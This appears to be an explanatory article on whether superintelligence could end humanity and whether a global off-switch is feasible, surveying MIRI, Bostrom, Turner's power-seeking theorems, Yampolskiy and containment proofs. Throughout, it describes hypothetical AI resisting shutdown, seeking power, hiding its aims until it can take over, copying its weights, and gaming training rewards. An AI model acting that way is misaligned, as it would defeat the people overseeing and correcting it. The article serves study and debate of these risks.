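# Whether superintelligence threatens human survival, and the case for a global off-switch

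## What superintelligence, existential threat and global off-switch mean

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would substantially outperform the best humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Some researchers, including the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, argue that people could not control such a system and that it would probably end humanity. Others conclude from this that the world needs a global off-switch, meaning the technical, legal and institutional capacity, built in advance, to stop dangerous AI development and use everywhere.

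Both claims have prominent opponents. US President Donald Trump has dismissed existential fears about AI as a hoax, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, regards market incentives and legal liability as the best safeguards, according to RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026). Other heads of AI companies have moved the opposite way. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower progress, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly backed the call, as reported by Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*

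### Superintelligence and existential threat

A superintelligence must be capable across a broad range of tasks, so a chess program that beats every human but can do nothing else does not qualify. The definition includes the word "nearly" because some tasks have a ceiling. In noughts and crosses, for example, no player can force a win, however clever, because competent play on both sides ends in a draw.

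The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has worked on the dangers of advanced AI for two decades, uses a narrower definition. In a briefing on extinction risk, MIRI (2024) defined superintelligence as AI that can substantially surpass humans in all strategically relevant activities, such as economic, scientific and military ones. The arguments about danger depend only on superiority in these activities. A system that outdid every human at engineering and war but wrote dull poetry would meet MIRI's definition, though it might fail a strict reading of the broader definition.

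No publicly known system meets either definition in December 2026. The leading models write working software and carry out long computer tasks as agents, programs that choose and take a series of actions with little supervision. They also help build their successors. Anthropic has stated that its model Claude leads more than a quarter of the company's research and development work, as RTL Today noted in September. People still lead the larger part. In September 2024, MIRI would not rule out superintelligence within a year or two, and would have been surprised if it were still several decades away. More than two years have passed without superintelligence, but this does not refute MIRI's view, because it gave the shorter period only as a possibility.

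An existential threat is something that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's power over its future. The philosopher Hilary Greaves argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that extinction is a catastrophe only if it comes early. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy, and extinction then would not be a catastrophe in any sense that matters for decisions.

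The other half of the definition covers a future in which people survive but no longer decide anything important. In *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2015) compared this to the situation of chimpanzees. They are stronger than humans, pound for pound, but their fate depends far more on what humans do than on what they do themselves.

Loss of control, a weaker notion than existential threat, means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. An agent that ignores its operator for an afternoon, until a technician cuts off its server, does not threaten human survival. People disagree about whether the same failure in a far more capable system would be permanent.

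### How a model is trained, stored and run

A language model is a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions that turns an input, such as the text so far, into an output, such as a probability for each possible next word. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. At first they are random and the output is gibberish. Developers then feed the network a passage of text, compare its prediction with the word that follows, calculate for each weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and adjust all the weights accordingly. They repeat this over trillions of words. Further training strengthens whatever in the network produced answers that graders preferred or solutions that passed a test.

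These models' behaviour comes from training rather than from rules that developers write. MIRI therefore calls them more "grown" than designed, and engineers generally cannot explain why a model makes a particular choice. Training can also lead to misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. It selects for behaviour that developers can observe and grade, and more than one inner mechanism may produce behaviour that earns the same high grades.

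A common rule of thumb gives the size of the job. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each weight and each token, a token being a word or a fragment of one:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Using round figures for illustration, training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One specialised chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 475 years to do this, and ten thousand such chips would need about 17 days. Compute, the computing power used to train or run AI, is therefore mostly housed in large buildings that use a lot of electricity, and inspectors can find these buildings.

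The finished model is small by comparison. At two bytes per weight, the model in the example takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Anyone with the file and a handful of chips with enough memory to hold the weights can run a copy. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and they cannot recall these open-weight models. Others keep the weights on guarded servers, but a thief, or conceivably the model itself, might still copy them.

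Cutting the power to a running model stops the chips but leaves the model's file intact, so someone can start it again. Deleting the file ends the model only if no other copy exists. Denying access to chips works even against copies that nobody has located, but only where the denial is enforced. A developer elsewhere can keep training the next model while any of these measures is in place.

### From Turing's power switch to MIRI's off-switch

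The idea of switching off a machine cleverer than its makers is older than the field of AI, which is usually dated to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. The mathematician Alan Turing gave two radio talks on intelligent machines in 1951, and *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes both at length. In the talk of 15 May, Turing asked where a machine that thought more intelligently than people would leave them. He said people might keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments". He assumed this would work, but thought people would still be humiliated, which he likened to being overtaken by the pig or the rat. He expected this humiliation, if it came at all, within the next thousand years. In the other talk he went further, saying that machines would not die, could sharpen their wits on one another and would soon outstrip human powers. At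 some stage, he said, people should expect the machines to take control, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872).

Gonçalves reads Turing's remarks as satire with a serious purpose, aimed at intellectuals who might give up independent thought to keep their power. On this reading, Turing believed such machines were possible and hoped they would help distribute power more widely. His remarks would then support the possibility of superhuman machines but offer little evidence that they would be a disaster.

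Even if a machine doesn't resist being turned off, the person in charge may lack the information to turn it off in time. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described this weakness in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He observed that machines already worked faster than people could follow, and that draughts-playing programs could beat their own programmers after ten to twenty hours of practice. With a machine that fast, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He gave the example of the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to fetch water and might drown while still searching his master's books for the spell that stops it. He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold stock before learning that he should have halted production six months earlier.

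In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, imagined a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. This follows only if the machines' design ability grows at least as fast as the difficulty of improving them. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers quote the proviso as a warning, but Good opens the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

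In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) linked Good's passage to existential risk. He argued that an intelligence explosion would deserve the utmost seriousness even if people knew its probability was moderately small, and that they do not know this. In a 2015 talk, he answered the objection that people would just shut the machine off. He said they may have come to depend on it, and asked where the off switch to the internet is. He added that an intelligent adversary plans ahead, and that chimpanzees and Neanderthals had good reason to switch humanity off but never managed it. He did not trust confinement either, since human hackers find bugs in secure software and talk employees out of their passwords. He proposed working out in advance how to build a superintelligence that shares human values, and was fairly optimistic that this could be done.

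MIRI accepted most of that diagnosis in 2024 but rejected the optimism. It judged the field to be nowhere near a solution, and doubted that researchers could tell a working solution from a fatal one, even in a well-funded crash programme. It concluded that the only remaining option was delay, enforced by a worldwide ban. Since governments were not ready to enact a ban, MIRI asked them to first build what it called the off-switch. This meant identifying the relevant parties, tracking the relevant hardware, confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored and secured sites, and settling the plans and chain of command for a shutdown decision. MIRI has since worked out this design in more detail. Its switch applies to an industry rather than to a single machine, as Turing's did, and is meant to be used before any superintelligence exists.

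### Three things called an off-switch

By the autumn of 2026, people in the public debate were using much the same words for mechanisms quite different from what MIRI had asked for. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark floated mandatory kill switches for AI systems, and a bill before the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to shut down their own products.

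A **kill switch** stops one AI system, or one company's systems. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, gave Hall the everyday example of the one big switch in a factory that shuts off all its machines. An AI kill switch can be nearly as simple where a company controls the servers. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, called a local cut-off "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable.

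An **emergency shutdown** stops an AI that is already acting outside human control, possibly on many machines. Shutting down one copy would leave the others running, and they might go on copying themselves. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, gave RTL Today the example of an AI used to spread a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. Defenders would have to interrupt the copies on every device at the same time.

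The closest familiar comparison to a **global off-switch** is the grounding of an aircraft type. Grounding a fleet requires a register of who owns the aircraft, airports that will refuse them, authorities in many countries that act together, and someone entitled to give the order. The engine controls in each aircraft are of no use for this. The equivalent order in AI would be a halt, meaning a worldwide stop to frontier AI development, which is work on the most capable models.

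Much of the disagreement about "the off-switch" comes from applying an argument about one of these to another. Vermeer's example of unplugging a cable is a good answer to anyone who doubts that a company can stop its own chatbot. He did not offer it as evidence that an emergency global shutdown would work, and told Hall that doing such things on a global scale would be "an almost impossible thing to do". Bostrom's point about an adversary who plans ahead is a strong objection to any switch meant for use against a superintelligence that is already running. It is a much weaker objection to a halt called before such a system exists, because the parties who might evade the halt are companies and governments, which are formidable but human.

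Objections to an off-switch also depend on which kind is meant. Thierry Poibeau of the French National Centre for Scientific Research told RTL Today that nobody can simply cut off AI, since an enormous number of companies run different software and no single person controls it all. That rules out a single red button, but MIRI's proposal already allows for this by relying on registers, inspections and a chain of command. Whether enough states would agree to it remains an open question. Papernot's worry about what would be lost also depends on what is switched off. Cutting off computing power would stop the hospitals and public offices that have come to rely on AI, along with the dangerous system. A halt on training new frontier models could leave existing services running, though it would mean forgoing improvements.

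Nitzberg suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip might need a message every minute to keep working. This mechanism would be a kill switch if the company that owns the chips sent the message, but part of a global off-switch if an international body sent it to all such chips. That body would then have power over other people's computers.

Other difficulties still apply. Any switch meant to be used only once trouble is visible faces Wiener's problem of knowing when to act, and whoever controls it may be reluctant to use it. Vermeer told Hall that even where a kill switch is trivial to build, companies have an incentive not to use it, because a shutdown would lose them money and ground to competitors. A state that believes it is in a race has a similar reason to hesitate.

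## Theoretical arguments that a superintelligence could end humanity

A global off-switch would be expensive to build and more expensive to use, so the case for one depends on how dangerous a superintelligence would be. Nobody has a superintelligence to study. Much of the case therefore consists of general reasoning about goals, training and power, and in its usual form it has five premises:

1. AI can greatly exceed human ability.
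2. Greater ability does not bring good goals with it.
3. Present training methods do not reliably give an AI the goals its developers intend.
4. Most goals give an AI reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
5. A much more capable AI would win a conflict with humanity.

Proponents conclude that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably wipe out humanity or permanently end its power over its future.

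An AI can have a "goal" in the sense used here without having feelings or wishes. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, which keeps playing to win whatever its opponent does and changes its plan whenever something blocks it. MIRI expects a superintelligence to have goals in the same sense, because companies want AI that can finish long projects despite surprises, and a system that gave up at each obstacle could not do that.

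The prediction of catastrophe depends mainly on the premises about training and power. Developers would have to miss the goals they aim for by a wide margin, and the resulting goals would have to give the AI reason to take power at humanity's expense. The other premises do not imply harm by themselves. A benevolent superintelligence would also exceed human ability and win a conflict if one arose. And if ability does not bring good goals, developers might still succeed in instilling them.

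Critics also dispute the other premises. People who see AI as a normal technology, one that spreads slowly and stays under the control of human institutions, doubt that superior ability would so easily lead to superior power. MIRI argues that there is nothing special about the human level of intelligence. The width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain, but engineers can often give an AI more computing power by connecting more chips. The program AlphaGo Zero learned to play the board game Go better than any human in three days, without studying any human games. However, an AI cannot practise running an economy the way it can practise Go, which has fixed rules and a clear winner and which a program can play against itself millions of times.

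### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that greater intelligence does not bring good goals. *Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow, 2024) explains that the thesis allows for a machine of any intelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, dance the Macarena or reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron. This is a good reason not to assume that an intelligent machine will work out what is right and then do it. But the thesis is about which minds are possible, not how likely they are. Gallow points out that an AI trained for a task may well be more likely to have that task as its goal than any of the countless other goals it could have.

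It may be possible to predict some of what a superintelligence would do even if nobody can predict its final goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, as Bostrom did later, that very different goals lead to the same sub-goals: staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own abilities and acquiring resources. This idea is called instrumental convergence. For example, an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi would stop calculating them if someone switched it off or gave it a new goal, so both would work against its present goal. It could calculate more digits if it had more processors. People might interfere, and they also use land and energy that could be used to run processors. Bostrom concluded that such an AI would in many situations have reason to acquire unlimited resources and to eliminate potential threats, including people.

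This reasoning conflates two claims. It is hard to deny that resources would help with most goals, but it does not follow that most intelligent agents will pursue them. Gallow remarks that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, because the wealth is worth less to him than the time it would take. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) writes that he has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

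Thorstad adds that the argument needs more than a general tendency to pursue power. Its proponents must show that agents would pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. People vary in how much power they pursue. Most want a salary, a few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

Some proponents answer that power would have very little downside for a superintelligence. Gallow replies that a downside is something an agent does not want, so anyone who calls it small is guessing at the agent's desires, and someone who accepts the orthogonality thesis has no basis for such guesses. Another answer is that an AI would lack the scruples that restrain people, but that depends on its training.

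### Why Yudkowsky and Soares think indifference is enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, expect present training to fail at this. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) makes the case for a general audience, and *The Problem*, which they wrote with others, sets it out more briefly.

The essay compares training with natural selection. Selection favoured passing on genes, but humans ended up wanting many other things that used to go along with it. A taste for sweet and fatty food, for example, once led people to nourishing meals and now leads them to junk food. In the same way, MIRI argues, an AI that developers select for good behaviour will probably pursue something that went along with good behaviour during training but later stops doing so.

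MIRI argues that testing would not reveal the problem, because an AI that has no chance of taking over is in a different situation from one that does. An AI could lie low until an opportunity came, as even fairly dim people know how to do. Developers would get one real test and could not learn from failing it. MIRI still expects that safe methods exist in principle, though finding them might take generations of researchers. Yampolskiy goes further, arguing that nobody could control a superintelligence.

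A superintelligence could end humanity without hating people. MIRI expects it to be as indifferent to humanity as builders are to the crabgrass on a construction site. It might take the air, water and sunlight people need, because almost any project can use matter and energy. It might remove people to prevent them from building a second superintelligence with different goals. It might also kill them by accident. If it built self-replicating machinery at an exponential rate, the waste and heat could make the Earth uninhabitable within months.

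Under the law of comparative advantage, even a party that is better at everything gains from trading with a weaker one, so an economist might object that a superintelligence would gain from trading with humans. MIRI replies that the law does not hold when the stronger party gains more by overpowering the weaker one than by trading with it. After the car was invented, for example, people turned surplus horses into glue instead of continuing to trade with them.

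To judge who would win a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence, MIRI asks readers to imagine the AI as at least equal to a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than humans and never rest. They would do about two centuries of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that experiments would not speed up by the same factor. It expects the AI to calculate at length and run few trials, as designers of space probes do, and to favour tiny machines or engineered microbes, which allow quick experiments. How much anyone can achieve with few trials is an open question, since designers of space probes rely on physics that earlier experimenters had already tested.

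The argument that an indifferent superintelligence would cause human extinction is fairly strong, but it requires nearly complete indifference. A superintelligence that gave human survival even a small weight might spare people if doing so barely interfered with its other goals. It therefore matters a great deal how far training misses the intended values. Thorstad criticizes the argument on this point, noting that an AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless.

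The known cases of training gone wrong are small. In one, an agent trained to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests. In another, an agent rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes put a bucket over its head. Thorstad observes that no example comes close to the degree of error that the argument for human extinction requires, and that many involve very simple systems.

Older stories in which a machine takes a careless wish literally are less plausible now that language models understand far better what people mean. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, to imagine being a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. MIRI worries instead that developers cannot yet make an AI pursue any chosen goal, however well they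 word it, and that an AI can pass an ethics test without having human values. GPT-4o's answer in a conversation also doesn't show what the same kind of system would do with real power.

There is also some doubt about the single test. MIRI's argument assumes that experience with weaker systems will not teach researchers enough in time. A commenter on the version of *The problem* posted to the LessWrong forum estimated that a takeover would be about a third as likely if developers had three years with AI near human level before it became obviously superintelligent, though this is only one person's estimate.

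### LeCun's objection and the power-seeking theorems

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, rejects the idea that intelligence leads to a desire for power. In a 2019 article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people seek to dominate one another because they evolved that drive as a social species. Machines have no such history, so they would have the drive only if someone built it in.

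MIRI replies that an AI could treat people and shutdown as obstacles without anyone building in an instinct to do so. If an AI's goal is to move a ball up a hill, a person standing in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall would be. Shutdown is also an obstacle, because the ball is less likely to reach the top if the AI is off. LeCun may be right about instincts, but MIRI's argument requires only that an AI have a goal and be able to plan for it.

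*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) addresses this dispute using Markov decision processes, mathematical models in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward possible.

A simple case shows the idea. Suppose that shutdown leads to one final outcome, while staying on lets the agent choose among n others. Draw a reward for each of the n + 1 outcomes at random, independently and from the same continuous distribution. The agent will aim for the outcome with the highest reward. Each outcome is equally likely to come top, so shutdown is best with probability 1/(n + 1), and therefore:

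probability that staying on is best = n/(n + 1)

If an AI is equally likely to prefer any of the available outcomes, the chance that it does best by staying on is 50% with one alternative to shutdown, 90% with nine, and 99% with 99. Staying on is usually better because it leaves more outcomes available, so the calculation doesn't need to assume a survival instinct.

The published theorems hold even if rewards are not drawn independently. They concern all the ways of assigning a given set of rewards to the outcomes. If the rewards are 3, 2 and 1, and the outcomes are shutdown and two others, there are six arrangements. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, and staying on is better in the other four. Turner and colleagues proved that, for any set of rewards and an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run, at least as many arrangements favour ending up elsewhere as favour any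 given dead end. In Pac-Man, a player caught by the ghosts is stuck in one final state, while a surviving player can reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's score.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by the average reward an agent can secure from a given state. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, and a state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3. Power in this sense need not come at anyone's expense. They conjectured that optimal agents would tend to gather resources to the detriment of others, but wrote that they did not yet formally understand whether or when this would happen. They also noted that trained systems are rarely optimal, even when they outperform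 humans.

### Trained goals are not random draws

The 90% figure assumes that goals are drawn at random, but developers do not choose goals that way. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, and that training has fixed the reward for shutdown at 0.95 while the other nine remain random. Shutdown is then best whenever all nine fall below 0.95, which happens with probability 0.95⁹, or about 63%. The chance that staying on is best therefore drops from 90% to about 37%.

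The same calculation also gives some support to the other side. A more capable agent can reach more outcomes, and with a thousand of them, even a shutdown reward of 0.99 would be the highest in only about one in 23,000 draws. A shutdown reward above the range of the others would always be the highest, but an agent with that reward would be useless because it would switch itself off at once.

Thorstad questions whether we can learn anything about a particular agent by shuffling rewards. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could have valued robbing her instead. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, most ways of shuffling that person's values would make a crime the preferred choice. But the person is no more likely to commit one, because their values came from their upbringing rather than from a shuffle.

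He also asks what happens if developers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. In the simple model, if Dreamland contains m outcomes and the rest of the world contains n, staying out of Dreamland is best with probability n/(n + m). With nine outcomes outside and 91 inside, that is 9%. Either developers can make AI safe by offering it Dreamland, or the number of outcomes is a poor guide to what an agent will do. A defender of the theorems could reply that real goals depend more on the outside world than on Dreamland, but that reply makes an assumption about goals, and the theorems were appealing because they seemed not to need one.

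Gallow grants for the sake of argument that desires are drawn at random, and still finds less convergence than Bostrom did. In a one-off choice between two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either. A bias appears when one choice leads to further choices. Suppose an agent is offered a different prize each day, and taking one ends the game. On the first day it compares one prize with the best of all the later ones, so it will very probably wait, for the same reason that staying on wins in Turner's model.

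Gallow found two other biases, towards acts that leave less to chance and towards keeping current desires. He found none towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources as such. A preference for more choices can even work against survival. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. The roulette branch contains more later choices, so an agent with random desires that commits to a plan in advance will probably play. Gallow also warned against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to pick a number up to a billion will choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they will hardly ever choose either.

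Gallow considers the preservation of desires the most plausible of Bostrom's sub-goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) disputes even this one, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals.

Alexander Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, has since become one of their sharper critics. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) wrote, "I'm kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments." He was criticizing a related argument, that training will probably produce AI that schemes against its developers because more possible goals fit scheming than fit honesty. He repeated an example about a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems, out of 100 million possible pairs. Almost every function that fits those 992 answers gets most of the others wrong, so by counting alone we would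 expect the network to fail, yet in practice such networks learn to add. The result depends on which functions training tends to find, and we can't learn that by counting the possible ones.

Turner also objected to the idea that a trained system pursues reward. Reward is a signal that adjusts the network's weights, and training can produce a network that does not pursue it. He regretted that this confusion had led him to spend thousands of hours on power-seeking theorems.

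Defenders have several replies. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) had already extended the results from optimal agents to a range of other ways of making decisions, including some that learn. This answers the complaint that real systems are not optimal, but not the complaint about counting. A reply to *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* objected that the people usually associated with counting arguments do not endorse counting functions. They might instead count settings of a network's weights, which is closer to what training searches through. Turner answered that nobody understands those settings well enough to do the count.

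The memo's scope is a more important limit. Turner excluded AI that developers deliberately train to act autonomously, and said he worried about people turning models into agents and giving them large projects. Leading companies now build and sell such agents, so his reassurance applies to less of the field than it did in 2024.

The objection to counting also applies to MIRI's comparison of a superintelligence's possible goals to lottery tickets, most of them losing ones, because training does not select goals at random. MIRI's comparison with natural selection is better support, because it describes a way for goals to go wrong without relying on counting. But it rests on one case, and natural selection is quite unlike the training of a language model. Gallow concludes that nobody can identify the dangers of AI by reasoning alone, and that researchers need to find out what desires, if any,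 AI systems actually acquire.

### Disempowerment without a takeover

Humanity could also lose its power without any AI seizing it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this gradual disempowerment in a 2025 paper, summarised in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026). The economy, culture and the state could each drift away from what people want, because the incentives within each reward the use of AI. People would end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

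A firm that keeps people in jobs that AI does better may lose customers to a competitor that replaces them. A government that draws most of its revenue from automated companies needs its citizens' work less, so it has less reason to listen to them. People could lose influence in this way even if every step is legal, voluntary and profitable, and no AI system resists shutdown or hides its aims.

This route requires AI that outperforms people at most work, but the AI need not seek power or win a conflict. The argument also assumes that institutions serve people largely because they depend on people. That assumption is open to doubt, because many states support pensioners who do no paid work. But pensioners vote, and today's workers expect to become pensioners, so it is hard to tell how much of that support would survive if hardly anyone worked.

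It is also unclear whether disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three kinds, in which AI systems exercise power over people, undermine people's ability to get what they want, or play the main part in deciding humanity's future. According to Thorstad, Bales thinks many forms of disempowerment could fall well short of existential catastrophe. If people lived comfortably but no longer directed the world, that would be an existential catastrophe only if the loss of control were permanent.

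Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control even if no AI gains it, and AI far less capable than superintelligence could cause the loss. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, likewise thinks the debate has focused too much on rogue AI. In his view, the basic danger is the power superintelligence would provide, including easier ways to make dangerous technologies. An AI that faithfully obeyed its users would not remove that danger, because some users might want to do harm.

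An off-switch may not help against gradual disempowerment. A slow process gives people many chances to change course, but it may never produce an event alarming enough to make anyone use the switch. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people have lost, preventing AI from gaining too much influence, and strengthening human influence directly.

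## Yampolskiy's argument that superintelligence cannot be controlled

Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville thinks there is no safe way to build a superintelligence, whereas MIRI expects that researchers could eventually find one. In his view, a less intelligent agent cannot control a more intelligent one indefinitely, whatever its design, so more time and money for safety research would not solve the problem.

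In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) defines the control problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". Neither a safe machine that makes all the decisions nor an obedient one that carries out a disastrous order would solve this problem. He examines the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He grants that people can fully control a program that plays noughts and crosses, because they can check its source code, but he writes that "there is no such thing as partial safety" where human survival is at stake.

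He also places the burden of proof on those who believe control is possible, and notes that none of them has published a proof. It is reasonable to demand one from a company that is about to build such a system, but the lack of a proof is not evidence that control is impossible. That claim needs its own arguments.

### Explaining, predicting and verifying

The title of Yampolskiy's 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, lists three of the limits he claims. He also claims that nobody can fully verify an advanced AI. He had already collected the arguments in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), an earlier version of the 2022 paper.

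Yampolskiy concludes that for some decisions no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. An explanation that included every calculation behind a neural network's answer would be accurate, but nobody could follow it, and one short enough to follow would leave something out. This is plausible, but people seldom need a complete explanation. To decide whether to stop a system, they might need to know only whether it is deceiving them, though a simplified explanation could leave that out.

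Yampolskiy argues by contradiction that no person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence. If someone could, they could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he compared this to chess, where he can predict that a stronger player will beat him but not which moves that player will make.

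The chess example also shows how little the proof rules out. Someone who cannot foresee a chess program's moves can still be sure that it will never move a rook diagonally, because its code generates only legal moves. Safety depends on this kind of prediction about what a system will never do. But outside chess, nobody has written a complete list of the actions a system must never take.

Testing a system can reveal faults but cannot show that none remain. A mathematical proof can do more, but it covers only an assumed model of the machine and its surroundings, and it may contain mistakes. The computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned readers to beware of bugs in a program he had only proved correct, not tried. A system that keeps rewriting itself would also need a new proof after every change. Engineers face similar limits when they certify aircraft, but Yampolskiy does not accept the same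 standard for superintelligence because its failure, unlike a plane crash, could end humanity.

### Four ways to obey an order to stop

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by imagining a passenger in a self-driving car who says, "Please stop the car!"

- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it uses common sense and stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the hard shoulder.
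- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it does not wait for an order. It stops at a gym because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

He argues that none of these provides both safety and control, writing that "Humanity is either protected or respected, but not both." An AI under explicit control will carry out even a foolish or malicious order exactly as given. Under delegated control, people may be safe, but they no longer decide anything. Implicit and aligned control each sacrifice some safety and some control.

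Yampolskiy also offers a proof that explicit control is impossible. If someone orders the AI to disobey, it violates the order whether it obeys or not. This proof is weak, because a human employee given the same order would be in the same position, and no employer loses control of the staff that way. The AI could reply that the order makes no sense and keep obeying the others.

Yampolskiy's case against delegated control is more serious. He argues that an adviser with exactly our values would not be very useful, while one with different values, even better ones, would end up forcing them on us. The first claim is doubtful, because a doctor can share a patient's wish to recover and still be useful for knowing how to treat them. But a patient who cannot follow the doctor's reasoning has to rely on trust. Yampolskiy compares humanity's position to that of babies, who are better off being looked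 after by far more capable adults but are not in charge.

Whether aligned control counts as control depends on the definition. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) defines control as the ability to influence another system to bring about the states one wants. By that definition, a passenger who wanted a toilet and reached one was in control. The controllability paper defines control more strictly, as having the final say. Yampolskiy accepts that losing the final say need not threaten human existence, so the car example supports a conclusion about who would decide, not about whether people would survive.

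### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Yampolskiy also draws on proven results about what computers cannot do. The best known concerns the halting problem, which is to find a general procedure that works out, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever stop. A program that counts down from ten to zero stops, but one that starts at one and keeps adding one until it reaches a negative number never will. Watching a program run does not always settle the question, because one that has run for a year might stop tomorrow.

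Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a perfect checker existed. A programmer could use it to write another program, Contrary, which reads the text of any program and uses the checker to determine whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If the checker predicts that it would stop, Contrary runs for ever; otherwise, Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker cannot be perfect.

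In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. Rice's theorem does not cover facts about a program's text, such as its length, which anyone can check.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to harm. They supposed that a checker could decide whether any program would harm humans. For any program T, someone could write a longer program that first runs T in isolation and then runs a routine that harms people. The longer program does harm only if T stops, so the checker could be used to decide whether any program stops. Turing proved that no program can do this, so no general harm checker exists.

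They then assumed that a superintelligence could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world, and concluded that no algorithm could contain it. By containment they meant a strategy that blocks the machine's actions when there is reason to predict harm and allows them otherwise. The proof rules out only a strategy that never allows a harmful action and never blocks a harmless one. It does not rule out blocking every action, which would also prevent the machine from doing harm.

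### From every program to one system

The main objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, is that the theorem is about a single procedure that must work for every program, whereas an engineer has to deal with one system. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict, and engineers have proved much more complicated software correct.

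Alfonseca and colleagues tried to close this gap by assuming that a superintelligence can run any program. CSER replied that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. An AI that can run a program also might not choose to. Anyone with pencil and paper could in principle work through any program by hand, but people choose programs for particular reasons.

A verifier can also be cautious, approving only the systems it can prove safe. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that no fixed verifier can certify every system that complies with the rules beyond a certain complexity, measured as the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of symbols. A cautious verifier would therefore reject some useful systems, but it would not have to approve dangerous ones.

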